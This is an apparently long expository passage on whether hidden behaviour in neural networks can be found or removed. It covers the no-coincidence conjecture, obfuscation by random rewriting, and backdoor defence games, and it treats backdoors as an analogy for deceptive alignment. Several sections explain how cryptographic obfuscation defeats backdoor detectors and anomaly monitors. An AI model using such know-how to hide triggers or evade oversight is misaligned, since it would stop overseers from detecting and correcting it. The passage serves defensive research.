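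It may seem odd that a reader with unlimited time can't do much better, since such a reader could try all 2^n sign vectors and find z. But the same search would succeed on an honest matrix. For a fixed z, an honest row's product with z, divided by √n, is a standard normal number. It lies within a small distance κ of zero with probability about 0.8κ, so all m rows do so with probability about (0.8κ)^m. The expected number of sign vectors that work is therefore

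2^n × (0.8κ)^m,

which passes 1 when κ is about 1.25 × 2^(−n/m). For n/m = 100, that is about 10^(−30). An ordinary random matrix thus almost certainly contains vectors about as good as the planted one. The best known efficient algorithm reaches only about κ = √(m/n), which is 0.1 here. Finding anything remotely as good as the planted vector would solve lattice problems that post-quantum cryptography relies on.

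This result is the best evidence that unreadable structure doesn't need a designer, because the honest network contains collisions that nobody put there or can find. Bogdanov and colleagues conclude that "natural DNN instances inherently possess cryptographic properties". The result also weakens the argument that cryptography in a network requires exact arithmetic and therefore careful engineering, since the hardness here comes from multiplying by random real numbers.

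Gradient descent didn't create the structure, because the random layer stays frozen. The layer's mechanism is visible, since anyone can see that it multiplies by a matrix, but a reader can't find which inputs collide. The collisions are a fact about the function, like the satisfying assignment of a hard formula. An attacker who hasn't planted a key can't find them either. If the developer took the first layer from a public source of random numbers, nobody could plant a key, but the collisions would remain.

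### Whether an unlikely property always has a reason

The count above fully explains why collisions occur in nearly every random matrix of this shape. Safety researchers usually care more about properties that would be very surprising in a random network, such as never producing a certain output. Does such a property always have a reason that someone could check?

The mathematician Timothy Gowers has proposed that when an apparently outrageous coincidence occurs in mathematics, there is a reason for it. If 3s made up 11% of the digits of π instead of the expected 10%, mathematicians would look for an explanation rather than put it down to luck. The Alignment Research Center's *A computational no-coincidence principle* turns this idea into a precise conjecture about reversible circuits. In these circuits, each gate's inputs can be worked out from its outputs, so the whole circuit shuffles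 the possible strings.

Take reversible circuits on 3n bits. A circuit C has property P if no input that ends in n zeros leads to an output that ends in n zeros. The computational no-coincidence conjecture holds that there is a polynomial-time verifier V, which reads a circuit C and an advice string π, such that:

- For every circuit C with property P, some π of polynomial length makes V accept.
- For 99% of random reversible circuits, no π makes V accept.

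To see how unlikely P is, let n = 20. There are 2^40 inputs that end in 20 zeros, or about 1.1 trillion. If the circuit's outputs behave like independent random strings, each of them ends in 20 zeros with probability 2^(−20), or about one in a million. One would expect about a million such outputs. The probability of getting none is

(1 − 2^(−n))^(2^(2n)) ≈ e^(−2^n),

which is about 10^(−455,000) for n = 20. ARC suggests using random circuits with n² layers of n gates, where each gate acts on three bits. For n = 20, there are at most about 10^70,000 such circuits, so chance alone should not give even one of them property P. Some of them do have it. The circuit that flips every bit, for example, turns the final zeros into ones. The reason is obvious in that case, and the conjecture is that every circuit with property P has a reason of some kind.

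The count treats a random circuit as a random shuffle, which mathematicians have only partly justified. *Pseudorandomness Properties of Random Reversible Circuits* (2025) proves that circuits of modest depth are close to k-wise independent, meaning that their outputs on any k inputs look almost like those of a random shuffle. The required depth grows with k, so the theorem doesn't cover a trillion inputs to a fairly small circuit. *Faster Mixing of Higher-Dimensional Random Reversible Circuits* (2024) traces to a 2005 paper the further conjecture that no efficient test can tell these circuits from random shuffles.

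### Why the conjecture asks for a witness

The verifier only has to check a reason that somebody supplies, not find one itself, and it is allowed to make some mistakes.

Without the allowance for mistakes, the conjecture would almost certainly be false. For any ordinary circuit D with n input bits, we can build a reversible circuit that takes three n-bit strings x, y and z, leaves them unchanged if D(x) = 1, and flips every bit of z if D(x) = 0. If z starts as all zeros, it stays all zeros exactly when D(x) = 1, so the new circuit has property P exactly when D is unsatisfiable. If a perfect verifier existed, every unsatisfiable circuit would therefore have a short proof that it is unsatisfiable. This would imply NP = coNP, which ARC and most complexity theorists reject.

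With the allowance, V can accept any circuit that looks unusual in a way that might produce the property. Suppose a circuit leaves its first n bits unchanged and scrambles the other 2n with no visible pattern. By the same kind of count, it has property P with probability about 1/e, or 37%. V must accept every circuit of this type that has P, and because it may be unable to tell which ones do, it may have to accept them all. Acceptance therefore means only that the circuit has some structure that could explain the property. This is much weaker than the certificate the bank in earlier sections wanted, which would guarantee that a loan network never misbehaves.

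The advice string is there because reasons can be hard to find. Suppose V had to decide without advice, and someone disguised the bit-flipping circuit so well that no efficient test could tell it from a random circuit. V would have to accept the disguised circuit and reject most random ones, which would make it exactly the test that can't exist. (iO doesn't promise a disguise of this kind, because an obfuscated circuit may look nothing like a random one.)

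Obfuscation does not stop V from recognising the property if V receives the right advice. The advice can be the original circuit and the obfuscator's random bits, which are enough to reproduce the obfuscated code. V then only has to check that the original has the property for a reason it recognises. If V has no built-in guarantee that the obfuscator preserves the function, the advice can include a proof. Hardly any random circuit could have come from such a process, so V rarely accepts one wrongly.

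The same reply works for anyone who builds a circuit with property P and knows why it has the property, because the builder can write the reason down. Obfuscation, however strong, therefore can't refute the conjecture. A counterexample would have to come from a process that produces a circuit with property P without anyone knowing why the circuit has it. Gradient descent might be such a process.

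ARC formulated the conjecture in 2023 and says its research agenda partly depends on it. ARC hasn't worked on the conjecture directly for some time, and in 2025 it turned to the more concrete goal of beating random sampling. An ARC member acknowledged in a discussion of the post that many theoretical computer scientists think the conjecture is false. Aaronson is also sceptical. He suspects that when a network has such an unlikely property, it may usually have it "for some totally inscrutable and obfuscated reason".

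There is little evidence on either side. In the same discussion, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) describes a simpler version, about random graphs, that it has proved. If a graph has far more triangles than chance would allow, some short piece of advice always lets a fast verifier confirm that something is unusual. ARC thinks graphs are too simple a setting for this to be interesting.

### The same question for random networks

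Random reversible circuits don't closely resemble neural networks. The obvious alternative is a network with random weights that reads 2n bits and outputs n numbers. Its unlikely property would be that no input makes all n outputs negative. If the signs behaved like independent coin tosses, the expected number of such inputs would be the same as before.

In many random networks they don't. Dunbar and Aaronson (2025), in *Wide Neural Networks as a Baseline for the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture*, worked out when they do. They considered very wide networks whose weights have a standard scale, and followed the correlation between the network's responses to two different inputs from layer to layer. It shrinks to zero exactly when the activation function, the nonlinear function that each unit applies, is nonlinear and has an average of zero over standard normal inputs. The S-shaped function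 tanh satisfies this because its positive and negative halves cancel. ReLU doesn't, because its average is

∫₀^∞ z · e^(−z²/2)/√(2π) dz = 1/√(2π) ≈ 0.40.

Subtracting this constant from ReLU solves the problem. (The written version of Aaronson's talk gives the constant as 1/√π, which is a slip.) Dunbar and Aaronson's formula gives these correlations for two inputs that start at 0.50:

| Activation function | Start | After 1 layer | After 2 layers | After 3 layers |
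|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU(z) | 0.50 | 0.61 | 0.68 | 0.74 |
| ReLU(z) − 1/√(2π) | 0.50 | 0.43 | 0.36 | 0.29 |

With plain ReLU, a deep random network responds to every input in nearly the same way. It would then be no great coincidence if the network never gave an all-negative output, and a few trial runs will usually show whether it does. With the shifted version, responses to different inputs become nearly unrelated, and determining whether any output is all negative is as hard as the corresponding question for circuits.

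The result depends on an approximation that drops terms expected to be small in wide networks, and the width has to grow exponentially with the depth. The result makes the question well posed for neural networks but doesn't answer it.

Dunbar and Aaronson suggest that if the conjecture is false, inscrutable circuits can be common and we should expect to find them in AI models. That seems too strong. The conjecture is about every circuit with the property, so a tiny minority without explanations would refute it. We still wouldn't know how often such circuits occur, or whether training ever produces them.

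### Obfuscation by small random changes

Known obfuscators are so elaborate that it is hard to imagine gradient descent imitating one. In 2024, Canetti and colleagues proposed a much simpler candidate obfuscator. It picks a few neighbouring gates at random in a reversible circuit, replaces them with different gates that do the same thing, and repeats this many times.

For example, take three bits a, b and c, and two gates in a row:

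- flip b if a is 1;
- flip c if b is 1.

These three gates have the same effect on every input:

- flip c if b is 1;
- flip c if a is 1;
- flip b if a is 1.

If a = 1 and b = c = 0, both versions end with all three bits equal to 1. Anyone can check a single replacement, but after enough of them the original design should be unrecognisable. Canetti and colleagues compare this to a physical system that reaches thermal equilibrium and so loses all trace of how it started. The hope is that the final circuit looks like a random choice among circuits that compute the same function. Such a disguise would defeat a verifier without advice, and the list of replacements would serve as that advice.

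Nobody has proved the method secure. *More Efficient k-wise Independent Permutations from Random Reversible Circuits via log-Sobolev Inequalities* (2024) notes that the method assumes random reversible circuits look random to efficient tests after a modest number of steps. Cryptanalysts have also had little time to attack it.

But if a long series of small random changes that preserve the function can securely obfuscate a program, then obfuscation doesn't need keys, encryption or algebra. Training is a little like this process, because its steps are noisy, and once a network performs well, the noise may keep moving its weights among settings that compute nearly the same function. If unreadable settings vastly outnumber readable ones, a long random walk would probably end at an unreadable one. The limits on learning parity functions wouldn't prevent this, because the network would already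 have learned its function.

This comparison is a conjecture, and there are good reasons to doubt it. Random rewriting can add gates, whereas a network has a fixed number of units, and nobody knows whether unreadable settings outnumber readable ones at a fixed size. Gradient noise also isn't neutral, because it weakens as the network fits its examples better and nearly stops when the fit is perfect. Changing one group of weights into an equivalent group may also require passing through settings that perform badly, and training would work against that.

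Weight decay also pushes against scrambling. The network that learned to add numbers modulo 113 first memorised its training examples, then developed the method that uses angles, and lost the memorised part with further training. Long training with weight decay therefore made it easier to read. This is one small network on a task with a neat solution, and a network trained without weight decay might behave differently.

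### What would settle the question

ARC expects that the standard axioms of mathematics can neither prove nor refute the no-coincidence conjecture, even if it is true, because a proof would have to rule out that some circuit has property P by chance.

*Amplifying the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture* points out that disproving the conjecture would also prove that NP and coNP differ, and therefore that P and NP differ. A disproof is therefore at least as hard as settling one of the most famous open problems in computer science. If NP equalled coNP, every circuit with property P would have a short proof of it, and V could check that proof. The post nevertheless leans towards the view that the conjecture is false.

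Someone could gather more modest evidence by proposing a specific verifier and inviting others to find circuits with property P that it misses. The best test circuits would probably come from an automatic search, since designers can explain their own circuits. Researchers could train many small networks to have some very unlikely property, then see whether anyone can explain how each one achieves it. Failures would be weak evidence at first, but stronger if they persisted after researchers had learned to explain most of the networks.

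The comparison between training and random rewriting is easier to test. Researchers could take a network whose mechanism they know, such as the one that adds modulo 113, and keep training it for a very long time with noisy gradients and no weight decay. At intervals, they would check whether an interpreter that could read the original network can still read the current one. For comparison, they could make random changes to a second copy that preserve its function, and test the same interpreter on it. If the trained copy stayed readable while the rewritten one did not, the analogy would be much less convincing.

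Ruling out every efficient interpreter for ordinarily trained networks would require a proof that any such interpreter could also be used to solve a problem cryptographers believe to be hard. Bogdanov and colleagues rely on a proof of this kind for the collisions in a random first layer. Their proof works because the layer's weights follow a simple, known distribution, but nobody has a comparably simple description of the weights that gradient descent produces.

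## Whether hidden behaviour can be caught or removed without reading the network

A bank that cannot explain its loan network might still use it safely. If the network misbehaves only on rare inputs, the bank could try to recognise such an input when it arrives, or compute each decision in a way that a rare fault is unlikely to affect. Neither approach requires an explanation of the mechanism or a certificate that covers every input, both of which obfuscation can rule out.

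### A game between an attacker and a defender

Christiano and colleagues study the first approach in *Backdoor Defense, Learnability and Obfuscation*. Their defender receives a particular input and has to decide whether it triggers a backdoor. They chose this task because detecting whether a network contains a backdoor at all can be infeasible if the backdoor was planted with cryptography.

The game uses a class F of functions that label each input 0 or 1, such as all networks of a given design.

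1. The attacker chooses a probability distribution D over inputs and an original function f from F.
2. Chance picks a trigger x* from D.
3. The attacker, who now knows x*, chooses an altered function f* from F. It must give x* a different label from f, but it may differ from f on at most a fraction ε of inputs drawn from D.
4. A coin toss decides whether the defender receives f with a fresh random input or f* with the trigger x*. The defender then accepts or rejects.

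The defender wins if they accept the first pair or reject the second. They have the function's complete description, including any weights, and can run it on random inputs from D. The attacker knows the defender's method in advance. A class is ε-defendable with confidence 1 − δ if some method wins with probability at least 1 − δ against every attacker.

The rule that chance picks the trigger restricts the attacker, but without it even very simple classes would be indefensible. One example is the class of password programs, each of which outputs 1 on a single n-bit string and 0 on all others. If the attacker could see the trigger x* before choosing f, they could let f be the program whose password is x*, and f* a program with some other random password. Whether given f or f*, the defender would then receive a password program and an unrelated random string, so no method could beat guessing.

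In the actual game, the attacker has to choose f before the trigger x* is picked at random. The password in f almost certainly differs from x*, so f outputs 0 on x* and f* has to output 1. If all strings are equally likely, the defender can almost always win by rejecting whenever the program outputs 1.

### Predicting what the honest function would have done

The voting defence estimates how f labels the suspicious input, since the defender may have only f*. The defender draws a small random sample of inputs, labels them with the function they received, and uses a learning method to predict the suspicious input's label from that sample alone. They repeat this with fresh samples and reject the input if most of the predictions disagree with the function's output on it.

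This works because f* agrees with f almost everywhere. A small sample probably contains no input on which they differ, so the resulting prediction at x* is f(x*), but f* outputs the opposite.

For example, suppose incomes range from 1 to 100 (in thousands of dollars) and are all equally likely. The honest rule approves incomes of 50 or more. The randomly chosen trigger is 23, so the consultancy alters the rule to also approve 23. The bank receives the altered rule and an application with an income of 23. For each vote, the bank samples four incomes and copies the rule's decision on the one nearest to 23.

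| Vote | Sampled incomes | Nearest to 23 | Rule's decision there |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12, 31, 58, 77 | 31 | Refuse |
| 2 | 8, 23, 64, 91 | 23 | Approve |
| 3 | 19, 45, 52, 88 | 19 | Refuse |

Two of the three votes are for refusal, but the rule approves, so the bank rejects.

The second vote was wrong because its sample contained the trigger, which happens with probability 1 − 0.99⁴, or about 3.9%. A vote is also wrong if all four incomes are 50 or more, which happens with probability 0.51⁴, or about 6.8%. Each vote is therefore wrong about 10.7% of the time. A majority of three votes is wrong about 3.2% of the time, and a majority of nine about 0.1%.

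More votes don't help with honest inputs that are hard to predict. At an income of 49, the nearest sampled income is above the threshold about half the time, so the bank may reject an honest refusal.

### How strange the altered function has to be

With unlimited computing time, the success of the best defence depends almost entirely on the class's VC (Vapnik-Chervonenkis) dimension. This is the largest number d for which functions in the class can label some set of d inputs in all 2^d ways. Rules that approve everyone above some income have d = 1, because no such rule approves the lower of two incomes and refuses the higher. Allowing each rule one exception raises d to 3. These rules can label three incomes in all eight ways, but approving the lower two of four incomes and refusing the higher two would take two exceptions.

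In 1994, Haussler, Littlestone and Warmuth found a way to predict a new random input's label from m − 1 labelled examples with an error rate of at most d/m. A larger sample makes the prediction better, but is also more likely to contain an input on which f and f* differ. The probability of that is at most (m − 1)ε. Christiano and colleagues choose m just above 1/(5ε), which keeps this probability to one in five, and let voting take care of the rest. With enough votes, the defender misjudges honest pairs with probability at most 2d/m, and pairs with a trigger with probability only slightly above 4d/m. Averaging the two gives

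probability of winning ≥ 1 − 15dε.

For d = 10 and ε = 1/10,000, each vote uses 2,000 examples and the defender wins at least 98.5% of the time.

No method can do much better. The attacker can pick d inputs that the class labels in every possible way, choose a labelling at random, and flip the label of the trigger. The result is another random labelling, so the defender cannot detect the change. This limits the defender's probability of winning to 1 − ½(d − 1)ε, or ½ if that is larger. The defence is therefore reliable exactly when ε is much smaller than 1/d. When the trigger is rare, the attacker has to choose a function that is unusual for its class, which the defender can exploit.

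Large networks can easily meet this condition. Even when d is a trillion, a trigger that affects one input in 2^128 makes 15dε about 4 × 10^(−26). The obstacle is that the 1994 prediction method takes exponential time.

### Defence that is easier than learning

An efficient defender can replace the slow predictor with any efficient learning algorithm. The usual standard is probably approximately correct (PAC) learning. A class is efficiently PAC learnable if a polynomial-time algorithm can take random labelled examples and, with high probability, produce a program with a low error rate. The algorithm must work for every function in the class and every distribution of inputs. Christiano and colleagues prove that every efficiently PAC-learnable class is also efficiently defendable, as long as ε is below some inverse polynomial in the input length and 1/δ. The defence in their proof uses slightly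 more than 200 ln(1/δ) votes, or 922 for 99% confidence.

Defence can also be possible where learning isn't. A program might return labels that look like independent coin tosses, except on one input, whose label is written into the code. Nobody could learn the labels from examples, but a defender with the code can check whether a suspicious input is the exception. Christiano and colleagues prove this for programs that consult a shared source of random bits, and conjecture that a version with pseudorandom functions exists. They admit the example is somewhat contrived.

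Decision trees are a more natural case. A decision tree checks one input bit at a time and branches on its value until it reaches a leaf containing the label. Suppose a tree has at most s leaves and all inputs are equally likely. The defender runs the tree once on the suspicious input, counts the k different bits the tree checks, and rejects if 2^(−k) ≤ δ/s.

An honest tree rarely causes a false alarm. A leaf reached after checking k bits receives a fraction 2^(−k) of all inputs, so each leaf that would cause rejection receives at most a fraction δ/s. There are at most s such leaves, so together they receive at most a fraction δ of all inputs.

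The altered tree, however, usually gives itself away. If the trigger reaches a leaf at depth k in the original tree and depth k* in the altered one, at least a fraction 2^(−k−k*) of all inputs reach both leaves. The trees disagree on every one of these inputs, so

2^(−k−k*) ≤ ε.

The trigger was picked at random, so its depth in the original tree, k, is probably small, and its depth in the altered tree, k*, must then be large. With s = 1,000 and δ = 0.01, the defender rejects at a depth of 17 or more. If the attacker can change only one input in 10 billion and k is 10, then k* is at least 24, which is above the threshold.

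This defence takes no longer than running the tree, but nobody knows whether such trees can be learned efficiently from random examples. The proof requires uniformly random inputs. Christiano and colleagues call the defence "mechanistic" because it relies on how the tree reached its answer and doesn't compare that answer with others.

A similar check for logical formulas might look for gates that receive an unlikely combination of inputs. Thomas Read found a formula that gets past this check. Let the original output 1 when x₃ and x₄ are both 1, and alter it to

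((x₁ OR x₄x₂)x₂ OR x₄x₃)x₃,

where terms written side by side are joined by AND. This simplifies to x₁x₂x₃ OR x₄x₃, which differs from the original only on the input 1110. In longer versions of the simplified formula, the first term is almost never 1 on random inputs, so a trigger that makes it 1 stands out. In the nested form, every gate receives every combination of inputs at least one time in eight, whatever the formula's length. A mechanistic defence may therefore have to rewrite a formula before checking it.

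### Why obfuscation can defeat the defender

Checking for an exception written into the code works only if the defender can find it there. Christiano and colleagues prove that if one-way functions and indistinguishability obfuscation (iO) exist, the class of polynomial-size circuits has no efficient defence.

The proof uses a puncturable pseudorandom function F_K. Anyone who has the key K can make a punctured key for an input x*, which computes F_K correctly everywhere except at x*. To an efficient reader who has only the punctured key, F_K(x*) still looks like a random bit. Cryptographers can build such functions from any one-way function.

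The attacker picks a random key, makes all n-bit inputs equally likely, and uses the first and last of these programs. The middle one appears only in the proof. All three are the same size and go through the obfuscator.

| Program | Output at x* | Output elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Original, f | F_K(x*), computed with K | F_K(x), computed with K |
| Intermediate | F_K(x*), written in | F_K(x), computed with the punctured key |
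| Altered, f* | The opposite of F_K(x*), written in | F_K(x), computed with the punctured key |

The original and intermediate programs compute the same function, so iO makes their obfuscated versions indistinguishable. The intermediate and altered programs differ in one hardcoded bit. If a defender could tell these two apart, someone with only the punctured key could hardcode a guess for F_K(x*) into a program, obfuscate the program, and use the defender to learn whether the guess was right. The security of the punctured key rules this out.

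So no efficient defender can do noticeably better than guessing, even when given the complete code and the trigger. In the earlier proof about certifiers, the trigger was obvious once submitted, because the program output 1 on it and 0 on every other input. Here the normal outputs look random, so a wrong one doesn't stand out.

A bank would not use a network that makes decisions this way. If honest loan decisions follow a pattern that can be learned efficiently from examples, the voting defence still works on an obfuscated network, because it only needs to run the network. The impossibility result therefore applies to tasks whose right answers are hard to predict from other answers. Large language models may well perform such tasks. Even if they don't, retraining one hundreds of times to check a single output would be prohibitively expensive.

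### Removing a backdoor without finding it

In *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (2024), Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues take the second approach. They compare it to washing your hands, which removes germs you can't see and does no harm if there are none.

The idea goes back to work from the 1980s on correcting faulty programs. Suppose a program adds and subtracts modulo n, but gives wrong answers on 15% of inputs, scattered at random. To find x + y, we pick a random number u, use the program to compute x + u and y − u, and use it again to add the results, which cancels u. For 7 + 5 modulo 10 with u = 4, the steps are 7 + 4 = 1, 5 − 4 = 1 and 1 + 1 = 2, which is correct. This works even if the program gives the wrong answer for 7 + 5. Three steps that each fail 15% of the time give a wrong result at most about 45% of the time, so a majority vote over many choices of u is almost always right.

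The same trick could remove a backdoor. Given a suspicious input x*, the defender runs the network only on random inputs whose correct answers determine the correct answer at x*. This works only if the correct answers have a suitable structure.

Suppose the correct credit score is close to a linear function of n facts about an applicant, and applicants are spread evenly over a bounded convex region. The defender picks two points on a line through x*, chosen so that each point on its own is equally likely to fall anywhere in the region. The network is therefore probably accurate at both points. The defender extends the line through the two scores to estimate the score at x*, repeats this many times, and takes the median of the estimates.

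Goldwasser and colleagues prove that if the network is accurate to within δ/(20n) on all but a small fraction of inputs, this estimate is within δ of a clean value that doesn't depend on the network. This holds for every x*, even one the attacker chooses, except with negligible probability. The method needs no labelled data, and the number of runs doesn't grow with n, whereas learning the linear function from scratch would take at least about n examples.

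The estimate can be much less accurate than the network's scores. With 50 facts per applicant, the theorem guarantees an estimate accurate to within 1 only if the scores are accurate to within 0.001 on most inputs. This is because most of the volume of a high-dimensional region lies near its edge. A random point in a 50-dimensional ball of radius 1 has only a 2^(−50) chance of lying within ½ of the centre. If x* is at the centre, the two points used for the estimate are therefore likely to be near the edge and close together, which magnifies errors. If they are at distances 0.97 and 0.99 from the centre, errors of 0.001 in their scores can become an error of 0.098 in the estimate.

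Goldwasser and colleagues cover three kinds of correct answers:

| Correct answers are close to | Method | What the defender gets |
|---|---|---|
| A linear function | Extend a line through two random points | One clean answer, with errors up to about n times as large |
| A polynomial of degree d | Fit a curve through d + 1 random points on a line | One clean answer, with errors multiplied by up to the order of (nd²)^d |
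| A sum of parities that all have substantial weight | Use the network to find the parities, then measure their weights on honest data | A complete clean model |

The last row includes shallow decision trees and functions that depend on only a few input bits. Whatever the attacker does, any network that is accurate enough on average must give noticeable weight to the right parities. An efficient algorithm can find these parities by querying the network. Their new weights come from honest data, so the resulting model is almost statistically independent of the attacker's choices. For trees of depth log n, this procedure takes polynomial time, whereas researchers conjecture that no polynomial-time algorithm can learn such functions from random examples alone.

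For linear functions, honest data can also reduce the loss of accuracy if the noise in the true labels isn't malicious. The attacker then can't push the average estimate up or down for any applicant.

Randomised smoothing, a simpler method, runs the network on many inputs close to x* and combines the results. It helps against small malicious changes to an input but not against backdoors, since an attacker can corrupt the network on all inputs near x* without noticeably lowering its average accuracy.

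None of the three removal methods reads the weights, so obfuscating the weights doesn't hinder them. The defender can check the network's average accuracy using a modest number of examples, but generally has to assume that the correct answers have the right structure.

The two theories make nearly opposite assumptions:

| | Backdoor game | Removal |
|---|---|---|
| Who determines the distribution of inputs? | The attacker | Nature |
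| Who picks the suspicious input? | Chance | The attacker |
| What can the defender use? | The weights, and examples labelled by the suspicious network | Queries to the network, and sometimes honestly labelled examples |
| What must the defender do? | Recognise the trigger | Give an answer that the attacker can't control |

### Triggers that nobody planted

Christiano and colleagues study backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment, the possibility that an AI system learns to cooperate only when there are signs that it is in training. The altered function f* stands for the deceptive system, the original f for a fully cooperative one, and the trigger for an input on which the deceptive system stops cooperating.

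The analogy fails on an assumption central to the voting defence. The inputs on which a trained system misbehaves aren't random, since they result from its architecture and training data. There may also never have been a cooperative version of the system. Suppose a loan network has wrongly learned from a handful of cases that everyone from a certain village repays. A second network trained on its decisions might well learn the same rule, and the votes would then confirm the mistake. Christiano and colleagues find defences based on learning unsatisfying because a similar learning process produced the problem.

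The guarantee for removing a trigger covers every network that is accurate on average over a region of inputs, and every input in that region, so it holds whether or not anyone planted the trigger. But it requires the correct answers to be close to a linear function or a low-degree polynomial, and nobody has shown this for requests for medical advice or computer code. The suspicious input must also come from the region. If a system misbehaves on everything dated after a certain day, and its tests contained only earlier dates, the theorems don't apply to the later inputs.

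The iO result is also a poor guide to trained networks. Christiano and colleagues think ordinary training is unlikely to produce their construction, although they find it much more plausible that a trained network could be obfuscated in a looser sense. They note that a defender with the original key K could easily recognise the trigger. A record of training might help in a similar way.

### Asking whether the usual reason applies

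Checks that don't use a model's internals also face a general limit. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (2025) shows that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, there are serious computational barriers to filtering harmful prompts and responses. It concludes that external filters cannot achieve alignment.

Mechanistic anomaly detection would use the network's internals without requiring a person to understand them. ARC's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* illustrates the plan with the example of a diamond in a vault. Developers first collect cases in which the predicted video shows a diamond because the diamond really is there. They then find an explanation of why the network makes this prediction in those cases. When the network predicts a diamond for a new input, they check whether the same explanation accounts for that prediction.

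The usual explanation for why the video shows a diamond might be that light keeps reflecting off a stable arrangement of atoms. If a robber swaps the diamond for a fake between two frames, the video looks the same, but the explanation no longer applies because the arrangement of atoms has changed. Ordinary anomaly detection looks for unusual inputs, whereas this method looks for unusual processing. It may therefore treat an odd-looking input as harmless if the network handles it in the usual way, and it can flag an ordinary-looking input if the network does not.

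This would remove the main weaknesses of the other defences, since it doesn't assume that the trigger is random, that someone planted it, or that the correct answers have a simple algebraic form. Counting the bits that a decision tree checks is a small example of this idea. If the method flagged an act of deception, developers could shut the system down and retrain it on that case. ARC notes that this might not be enough if even a temporary shutdown would be catastrophic, or if people couldn't judge the flagged case correctly.

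To make this work, researchers need to define what an explanation is, find explanations efficiently, and measure how much of a particular output an explanation accounts for. In the early version of the plan, which followed work in 2022, ARC devoted about a third of its research effort to the definition and another third to using explanations to detect anomalies.

By 2026, ARC had mostly put mechanistic anomaly detection on hold while it tried to explain why models perform well at all. The staff member who described ARC's research that year lists the method as an optional part of the plan. He writes that it would solve both deceptive alignment and reward hacking if it worked, but that nobody has turned it into "a mathematically well-defined conjecture" and he can't say how it would work. Many of his colleagues remain optimistic. Mechanistic anomaly detection does not yet answer the obfuscation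 theorems, because it has not been stated precisely enough for them to contradict it.

### Where further evidence could come from

The most useful theoretical result would be an efficient defence for a natural class of functions that no efficient algorithm can learn. Christiano and colleagues suggest polynomial-size logical formulas, which are unlearnable under a standard cryptographic assumption. A defence for them would have to do more than relearn the function, so it might also work against triggers that training produces. A proof that no such defence exists would show that the problem extends to circuits too simple to contain known obfuscators. They also want to see versions of the game in which the defender learns how the function was made.

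It is not yet known whether any task people use large networks for has the structure the removal method needs. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest using the network's weights, which their current methods ignore.

Experiments could start with planted triggers. ARC proposes that defenders commit to a detection method before attackers decide how to insert a backdoor, and says that reliable wins for the defenders would be meaningful evidence. But planted triggers are artificial, so ARC also proposes tests with mechanisms that occur naturally. For example, a language model asked whether at least one of two statements is true might answer "yes" because it treats the first as true, or because it treats the second as true. A detector given many examples of the first kind should flag examples of the second kind.

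Another proposed test uses the Game of Life on a 100 × 100 grid with two sensors, one 50 cells diagonally from the other. In every training case where the second sensor detects a live cell exactly 200 steps after the first, a single glider has travelled between them. In the test cases, two separate gliders hit the sensors with the same delay. The network's predictions for the sensors are identical in both cases, and nobody has inserted a backdoor. A detector that caught the two-glider cases without having seen one in advance would be better evidence about unplanted triggers than any number of successes against inserted backdoors.
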